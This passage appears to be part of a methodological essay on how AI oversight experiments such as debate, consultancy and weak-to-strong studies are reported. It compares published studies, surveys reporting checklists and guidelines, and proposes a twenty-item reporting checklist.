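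Submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those that answered "yes" to everything did worse than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors simply ticked every box. About a fifth of the submissions with no code also didn't explain their evaluation metrics, which can make the results impossible to interpret if a metric has several versions.

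Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklist answers so that readers could hold authors to them. The EMNLP conference did this in 2025, with a newer checklist of 23 questions. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 responses in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*. Authors who answered "no" were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of the explanations were poor, often very short or blank. In 6% of the checklists, answers contradicted each other. These results suggest that publishing the answers isn't enough to make authors careful.

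The newer checklist also has no question about how many people took part, a gap that matters for oversight experiments. Its five questions on human participants cover instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics. The number of participants was unclear in half of the papers that Belz and colleagues examined.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) objects that a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented the results could fill it in just as easily. Software that reads only the paper has the same weakness. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an AI assistant that assessed checklist answers at NeurIPS. In a test of whether people could game it, rewriting the explanations in the checklist led to better marks without any change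 to the papers.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the organisers of STAI-X, a 2026 conference, had an AI agent run authors' code. For every table and figure, authors gave the command that should produce it, the expected output and how far the numbers might vary. They also declared whether outsiders could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all. The agent tested these statements, human reviewers decided which problems to raise, and a paper with an unresolved problem could not appear in the proceedings.

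| Result of the agent's first check | Tables and figures | Needed clarification or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful | 85 | 17 |
| Successful | 48 | 3 |

Of the 133 checks on the 36 papers, 48 passed. Most of the unsuccessful checks did not lead to a request, for instance because an author may have declared that the data were private or that the full experiment would take too long. A passing check did not always mean that the experiment had been rerun, since a script can recreate a table from saved numbers. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, though in some cases nobody had confirmed a full reproduction. The pass rate alone would have made the papers look much worse than they were, while the requests gave readers missing code, corrections and explanations they can use.

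### Guidelines close to oversight research

Conference checklists have to suit every kind of paper, so they contain little about judges or prompts. Some more specialised guidelines have much more.

Shimorina and Belz's Human Evaluation Datasheet, which *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) summarises, covers the evaluators' background and training, what they see during the task, how fast they have to work and whether they can give feedback. Researchers can fill in most of it before the study starts. For an experiment with human judges, it's a better starting point than any of the conference checklists.

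In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 comparisons of models with people and found shortcomings in how researchers chose, instructed and described the people. An oversight team needs the same kind of information about its judges whenever it reports how well they do without help.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present a 14-item checklist called GUIDE-LLM. They asked 68 experts to rate the proposed items, then asked 80 to vote on a revised list, and kept the items that received more than two-thirds of the votes. The checklist covers models used as research tools, as simulated participants and as objects of study. A team that uses several models has to complete the relevant parts for each one, so a debate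 experiment would need separate entries for the debaters and the judge.

Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on REFORMS, a 32-item list for sciences that use machine learning. It is the strongest of these guidelines on leakage and uncertainty. STREAM (2025) is a standard for how AI companies report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones.

| Guideline | Judges or graders | Prompts or instructions | Model version |
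|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Who the people were, how the team recruited and trained them | Whether people and models had the same instructions and questions | Not its main concern |
| GUIDE-LLM | Whether people validated the model's output | Exact prompts, including system-wide instructions | Exact version, date of access, settings, memory between sessions |
| REFORMS | No specific item | No specific item | Covered through code and computing environment |
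| STREAM | Human graders' qualifications and agreement; checks on any model that grades | How the testers drew out the model's abilities | Exact version tested, and which safeguards were active |

None of these four guidelines was written for experiments in which advocates try to persuade a judge. A team could follow all of them and still not report whether a consultancy was assigned or open, so readers would have to work it out from the prompts.

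### Proprietary models, retired versions and private data

An exact model name is useful only while someone can still run the model. Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, and that the same model may behave differently on a website than through a programming interface because the hidden instructions differ. Some settings have also disappeared, and GPT-5, for example, doesn't let researchers set the temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, differences in hardware can change a model's output.

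A second team can keep its own copy of a model whose weights anyone can download, but one closed model in an experiment is enough to prevent an exact rerun. Arnesen and colleagues, for example, used a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge. Without access to it, another team could train similar debaters from Llama 3 but could not measure them in the same way.

Gundersen and colleagues point out that even while a closed model is available, outsiders can't see its training data, so they can't find out why it behaves as it does.

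Saved transcripts preserve part of an experiment after a model is retired. Suppose a retired judge scored 76% on a set of debates, and a new protocol scores 83% on the same questions with a newer judge. If the newer judge scores 80% on the old transcripts, four of the seven points gained come from the judge and three from the protocol and the debaters. Without the transcripts, nobody could separate these effects. Conversation transcripts are optional in GUIDE-LLM because they didn't get enough votes for the main list, but they should probably be compulsory for oversight experiments.

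When a paper's data are private, Pineau and colleagues suggest also reporting results on a public dataset, so that outsiders can test the method even though they can't check the original figures. A smaller run on public problems would have served this purpose in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues.

### Rerunning and comparing

Most of these checklists aim at reproducibility. The 2024 NeurIPS checklist includes a question about whether the paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. An oversight team could release all its code, prompts, questions and transcripts, use judges that remain available, and truthfully answer "yes", but still publish a result that readers can't compare with any other.

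| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82% | 80% |
| Assigned consultancy | 72% | Not tested |
| Direct answering | Not tested | 74% |

Anyone can rerun either experiment, but the two reports don't show which version of debate helps more. Team A's ten-point gain and Team B's six-point gain are over different baselines and on different questions.

A missing random seed prevents an exact rerun, but readers can still compare the result with others if the team reports the average and spread over several runs. Missing prompts are worse because they prevent a faithful rerun and may also hide a difference between two protocols with the same name.

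The limitations that language researchers admit to in their papers suggest that comparing results is a more common difficulty than replicating them. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorted these limitations into categories. It put 957 under evaluation flaws that prevent a fair comparison with earlier work, such as inconsistent set-ups and a lack of comparable baselines. It put 181 in a category for cases where missing documentation, code or settings prevent replication. The first category is broader, and researchers are unlikely to list a detail they forgot to report, so the true ratio is probably less than five to one.

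Experts don't necessarily give high priority to comparisons with other models or methods. When Feuerriegel and colleagues put their items to a vote, the exact prompts and the model version made the main list, but such comparisons did not.

With open materials, other researchers can fill some of these gaps. They could add the missing baseline by running direct answering on Team A's questions, as long as the original judge is still available. Otherwise, they would have to rerun every condition with a new judge, which means recruiting new people if the judges are human.

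A team that can't release its materials can still make its results comparable. Outsiders can't rerun that training study, but they can use the four accuracy scores it reports to recalculate its PGR from the older floor. The scores fit on one line of a table and reveal nothing about the private problems.

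## Which omissions block comparison between published oversight studies

One way to find out which missing details matter is to try to compare two published studies and note where the comparison fails. This is a more direct test than counting missing details, which only shows how complete a paper is.

The table codes ten oversight studies against twelve details needed to compare them. It reflects one coder's reading and is not a systematic review. "Part" means that the paper gives at least some of the detail, or gives the figures only in a chart. A question mark means that the coding is undecided, and it shouldn't count against the paper. A dash means that the detail doesn't apply. For transcripts and code, "yes" means that the paper links to a public release, which may be incomplete.

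| Detail | Michael 2023 | Burns 2023 | Khan 2024 | Kenton 2024 | Arnesen 2024 | Pallavi Sudhir 2025 | Recchia 2025 | Elasky 2026 | Kenton 2026 | Carro 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' scores alone | part | yes | yes | part | ? | part | yes | yes | yes | part |
| Ceiling set by the labels | yes | part | part | part | ? | ? | ? | part | part | ? |
| Direct answering | part | – | yes | part | ? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
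| Type of baseline named | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | part |
| Accuracy split by whether the advocate was right | yes | – | part | part | ? | part | part | yes | part | ? |
| Word budget | yes | – | yes | yes | ? | ? | ? | ? | yes | ? |
| Order of the answers | part | – | part | yes | ? | ? | ? | – | – | ? |
| Judge's training and feedback | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
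| Exclusions | part | ? | yes | part | ? | ? | yes | yes | ? | part |
| Clustering handled | yes | ? | part | yes | ? | ? | ? | yes | part | part |
| Transcripts released | yes | – | part | not found | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Code and model versions | part | part | yes | part | part | part | ? | part | part | part |

Michael and colleagues get "part" for exclusions because they restricted their results to questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, but didn't report how many sessions this removed. Their main results also list 154 human debates, while a table in the appendix lists 155. Khan and colleagues get "part" for clustering because they used a Latin square, a rotation that gives each judge a different pairing of questions and protocols, and charted the spread across judges and questions, but didn't name the test behind their p-values for the human results. Kenton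 and colleagues printed a few example transcripts from their 2024 study but didn't link to a full set or any code.

Of the 36 cells in the columns for these three studies, 19 are "yes", 16 are "part", one is "not found" and none is a question mark. The papers are well documented by the standards of the field, so the comparisons below have a good chance of succeeding.

### Comparing Khan with Kenton on QuALITY

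Kenton and colleagues built their 2024 study on the earlier one and reused its questions, so a reader might expect to compare the two studies' QuALITY scores. The table lists the details that must match for the comparison to hold, omitting the differences in word limits, drafts and answer order described earlier.

| Detail | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Can a reader match them? |
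|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 47 for the headline scores, 400 in an appendix | 128 sampled from the same 400 | Only with a list of the 128 |
| Wrong answer | Most tempting | Most tempting | Yes |
| Quotation check | Ignores punctuation and capitals | No mention of ignoring either | Only by rerunning |
| Judge in both studies | "gpt-3.5-turbo" | "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125" | No |
| Judge's reasoning | Has a thinking stage | Answers at once by default | Partly, from a side experiment |
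| Who questions the consultant | GPT-4-Turbo, whichever model gives the verdict | The judge itself | Only by rerunning |
| Scores on the shared questions | Chart | Chart | Only by measuring the bars |

Khan's 400-question results are the right ones to compare with Kenton's, but the paper shows them only as bars in a chart. Its headline figures for the model judge, such as 76% with debate, come from the 47 questions that people also judged. Readers can easily miss this because the methods section gives different labels to a set of 47 questions and a set of 153, and later parts of the paper use the 153-question set's label for the 47.

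Even if both papers had printed their numbers, the comparison would be uncertain. If the questions are independent and each counts once, a score near 76% has a 95% margin of about 12 points on 47 questions, 7 on 128 and 4 on 400. The margin on the difference between the two studies would be about 14 points with the headline scores and 9 with the 400-question scores. If both teams had published results for each question, a reader could compare the same 128 questions directly, which would remove much of that uncertainty.

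The shared judge, GPT-3.5, is also less useful for comparison than it looks. Kenton and colleagues included it partly to compare their results with those of Khan's team. The suffix in the name of Kenton's version refers to a release on 25 January 2024. Khan's team made their appendix runs between 3 and 26 January, so nearly all of those runs must have used an older release under the same general name.

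Even with the older release, the consultancy conditions would have differed. Khan's team generated one set of consultancy transcripts for the 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo questioning the consultant, and showed the same transcripts to every judge. GPT-3.5 therefore judged transcripts that contained a stronger model's questions. In Kenton's version it asked its own, which probably made consultancy a weaker baseline.

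The two papers also use different Elo scales to rate debaters. Khan's formula divides the difference in ratings by 400, and Kenton's divides it by 500, so a 200-point lead means a win rate of 76% in Khan and 72% in Kenton. Readers can convert Kenton's rating differences to Khan's scale by multiplying them by 0.8. The scale affects Kenton's conclusion that stronger debaters improve the judge's accuracy less than Khan found, because a graph of accuracy against Kenton's ratings would look a fifth flatter even if the effect were identical. The conclusion probably still holds, since Kenton also found a narrower range of accuracies, which doesn't depend on the scale.

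The comparison does establish the direction of the effect. In both studies, debate beat consultancy and answering without the story for every judge except Kenton's weakest. A reader can't tell how far the two studies differ on the size of the effect, because the scores aren't printed. Even if someone estimated them from the bars, the unreported version of GPT-3.5 would still prevent the comparison.

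### Comparing Michael with Khan on human judges

Human judges were right in 84% of debates between people in Michael's study and in 88% of debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo in Khan's. Chance alone could explain the gap. With 154 debates in one study and about 480 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +10 percentage points, even before allowing for the same person judging several debates.

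The studies are still worth comparing because they seem to disagree about something more important, which is whether debate helps judges more than consultancy does. Judges in Michael's study did no better with debates between copies of GPT-4 than with GPT-4 consultants, while judges in Khan's study did better with debate every time.

The two studies' questions match fairly well. Both teams took science-fiction questions that hurried readers usually got wrong and unhurried readers always got right. Khan's team also read every question and removed those that didn't make sense with two answers. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of their wrong verdicts in human debates, about three of 24, to a bad question. Removing those three sessions would raise accuracy from 84% to 86%. That overstates the correction, because it keeps the right verdicts on bad questions. There were probably some, since the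 debaters rated the official answer after every debate and called it ambiguous or wrong 13% of the time.

A reader could then try to adjust for how much room there was to improve. Khan and colleagues did this for their model judges by borrowing the PGR formula. They used the judge's score without the story as the floor and its score with the story as the ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for human judges.

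| | Floor | Ceiling | With debate | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 50% | 92.5% | 84% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 89% | 88% | 97% |
| The same, with the ceiling from the row for Michael | 60% | 92.5% | 88% | 86% |

The two studies' ceilings come from different methods. Michael's is an estimate of label quality based on the debaters' ratings. Khan's is the accuracy of the dataset's untimed readers on a broader set of hard questions, and the team expected the true figure for their own questions to be higher. Using the same ceiling for both studies removes most of the apparent difference.

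The floors are harder to reconcile. Michael's judges stated a probability before the debate, and 91% of these were between 45% and 55%. But someone who says "50%" might still guess right 60% of the time if forced to choose. Khan's interface forced judges to choose by not accepting 50% as an answer. If Michael's floor were really 60%, debate would have closed 74% of the gap instead of 80%. Michael's released data may settle part of this, since it should show how often the starting probabilities leaned towards the right answer.

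The interfaces also affect any comparison of judges' confidence. Khan's judges chose a probability between 5% and 95% in steps of five percentage points, so they could lose at most about 4.3 points on the base-2 log score for a mistake. The published rules for Michael's judges included no such cap. A reader with the original probabilities could limit those from Michael's judges to the same range and recalculate the scores.

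For the disagreement about AI debaters, Khan's first pilot is the closest match to Michael's study, closer than Khan's main experiment. The pilot began on 9 November 2023 and used GPT-4-32k without choosing among drafts. Michael's team had used a model of the same name that summer.

| | Michael's AI sessions | Khan's first pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 567 verdicts on 32 questions |
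| Accuracy with debate | 78% | At least 86% without judge interaction |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 80% | Below debate |
| Length | Consultant's limits doubled to match debate | No enforced limits |
| Help for the debaters | Example debates in the prompt | Instructions developed for the model, with a private scratchpad |

Several explanations are possible. Khan's debates may have had an advantage in length, because the team didn't control for it until the sixth pilot. The prompts may also have mattered. In Michael's AI debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in human debates, whereas Khan's later prompts included a warning that repetition would gain debaters nothing. Chance is also a possible explanation, since the 95% interval for Michael's 78% extends to almost 87%.

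With complete transcripts from both teams, a reader could count the repeated quotations and words, and give both sets of debates to one new judge. The studies would still not be comparable on how well human judges perform, because Michael's team coached its judges and Khan's team screened them. Both papers clearly report this difference in design, so fuller reporting would not remove it.

### Ranking the omissions by what they cost

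These attempts suggest ranking omissions by the work needed to repair them. The table starts with the cheapest.

| What the paper leaves out | What a reader can do about it |
|---|---|
| PGR from another floor | Recalculate it, if the paper gives all the scores |
| Elo on another scale | Multiply the differences |
| The judge's two error rates | Calculate them from accuracy, acceptance rate and MCC |
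| Actual lengths, repeated quotations, concessions | Count them in the transcripts |
| The effect of shared judges | Reanalyse the data, if each judge has a code |
| Scores on a shared subset of questions | Select the questions from the released data |
| A model judge's score with direct answering | Run the judge on the same questions, if it is still available |
| The version of a retired model | Nothing |
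| What people had practised or been told | Nothing, unless the team remembers |
| Sessions that nobody logged | Nothing |
| How many versions the team tried | Nothing, unless the team kept records |

The third row is less obvious than the others. Suppose a solver is right on a share *a* of problems, the judge accepts a share *r* of its solutions, and the judge's MCC is *M*. The share of all solutions that are both right and accepted is then

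a·r + M·√(a(1 − a)·r(1 − r))

With *a* = 0.70, *r* = 0.80 and *M* = 0.40 (invented figures), this comes to 0.63, so the judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 56% of the wrong ones. A reader could do the same calculation with the curves that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026, but the result would be approximate because the reward also includes penalties for format and length.

Releasing transcripts and code fixes more omissions than any other step. Readers can use them to recover details that the team never thought to report. But if recovering a detail requires running the model, readers can do so only until the company retires it.

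Omissions about the people in a study are usually the most expensive to make up for, because the experiment has to be run again. Khan and colleagues report over a thousand hours of judging for 6,476 verdicts, or more than nine minutes each. At $35 an hour, repeating the 953 verdicts in their final test would cost over $5,000, not counting recruitment or training, and the judges would be different people.

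This ranking of omissions differs from how authors tend to rank threats to reproducibility. The first obstacle to the comparison on QuALITY was a missing table of scores, which takes only a few minutes to add before publication. A missing random seed didn't matter in either attempt at comparison.

### A checklist of twenty items

The checklist restates the ranking as instructions. The first seven items apply to every report, and a team can skip any other item whose description doesn't fit its study. Teams can answer any item with "not done" or "not recorded".

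| | What to report | Which reports need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The questions used, listed by identifier, with the selection rules and the definition of a right answer | Every report |
| 2 | What each party could see, and which tools it had | Every report |
| 3 | Each party's score when working alone on the same questions | Every report |
| 4 | The comparison condition in a full sentence, including who chose the adviser's answer and who could ask questions | Every report |
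| 5 | The version, date, settings and full prompt of the model in each role | Every report |
| 6 | The main results as counts, separately for right and wrong answers or advisers | Every report |
| 7 | How many sessions, questions or runs the team started, dropped and analysed in each condition, with reasons | Every report |
| 8 | An estimate of label errors from people who rechecked a sample | Those with an answer key that may be wrong |
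| 9 | Length limits, how the team enforced them, actual lengths and the number of drafts for each role | Debate and consultancy |
| 10 | The order of the answers and how the team set it | Tasks that offer a choice of answers |
| 11 | The number of judges and how the analysis treats repeated judges, questions and debaters | Those with several results from the same source |
| 12 | The main measure and stopping rule chosen beforehand, and the number of versions tried | Those that claim to confirm a result |
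| 13 | Where to find transcripts, judges' answers and code, or the reason for withholding them | Those with data they could share |
| 14 | How the team found, paid, selected and removed judges, and what the judges knew about the subject | Human judges |
| 15 | Practice and feedback in each condition, and what judges knew about the hypothesis | Human judges |
| 16 | The spread of individual scores, and judges' opinions before the session | Human judges |
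| 17 | The full reward rule, including penalties, and whether the judge changed | Training runs |
| 18 | Reward, accuracy and judge reliability over time for every run, and how the team chose the point of comparison | Training runs |
| 19 | The scores of the floor, student and ceiling, how the team trained each, and the strong model's score before training | Weak-to-strong studies |
| 20 | Every set of correct labels that any model used, and who saw test scores and how often | Weak-to-strong studies |

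In a weak-to-strong study, the "parties" in items 2 and 3 are the supervisor and the strong model, and the "comparison condition" in item 4 is ordinary training on the weak labels.

Items 1, 5 and 6 would have allowed a much fuller comparison on QuALITY. A reader would have had scores for the same 128 questions and would have known at once that the GPT-3.5 judges were different. A checklist would not have made the human judges in the other comparison equivalent, but it would have saved the reader some searching, since Khan and colleagues describe the judges' training, the pilots and the dates of the model runs in three separate appendices.

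### Small teams and frozen baselines

Twenty items may be too many for a small team. Kenton and colleagues made about five million calls to language models for their 2024 study, while Elasky and colleagues are a team of three, two of them at a small research group. If reviewers treated every item as a demand for another experiment, large laboratories could comply much more easily than small teams, and some useful small studies would never appear.

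The objection is strongest for items that require new data. Khan's team needed 480 more verdicts on new questions to measure how well people answered without a debate. Rechecking labels on technical subjects also takes expert time. A team that can't afford this work can reasonably answer "not done" to items 3 and 8, so that readers know not to assume a 50% baseline or a perfect answer key.

The team already has the information for most of the other core items, because the experiment could not have run without question identifiers, prompts, model settings and counts. Recording these at the time takes perhaps an hour or two, much less than reconstructing them after a student has left. A small team also has more to gain from this than a large one, because its results are more likely to be useful when combined with someone else's.

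The ARRIVE checklist changed little when nobody compared it with the papers. Checking twenty items takes reviewers' time, and a conference that can't spare it would do better to check the first seven than to collect all twenty unchecked.

The second objection is that a checklist can keep a bad baseline in use. Suppose the field had adopted a checklist in late 2023 that required a comparison with assigned consultancy, as in Michael's study. Kenton and colleagues called that a weak baseline the following year, and Elasky and colleagues later chose open consultancy instead. Under that rule, Elasky and colleagues would have had to run a comparison they considered artificial or explain to every reviewer why they hadn't.

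Item 4 avoids this by having teams describe their baseline without prescribing one. Item 6 does the same for measures by having teams report counts, from which readers can calculate accuracy, macro-F1 or MCC. Some risk remains, because reviewers may start to expect whichever baseline appears in most completed checklists, and a team with a better idea may decide not to argue for it.

On the other hand, continuity between studies makes them easier to compare. Kenton and colleagues made a partial comparison on QuALITY possible by keeping the earlier questions and most of the prompts, and by listing many of their changes. A team that introduces a better baseline can help readers by also running the old one once, on a modest sample. Sometimes this requires no new runs, as when Kenton and colleagues drew their open consultancies from the assigned ones.

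The checklist should be as easy to change as the baselines. It needs a date and a version number so that a team can say which version it followed, and revisions should remove items as well as add them. Item 10 is a likely candidate for removal, because answer order does not matter in experiments where the judge accepts or rejects a single solution.
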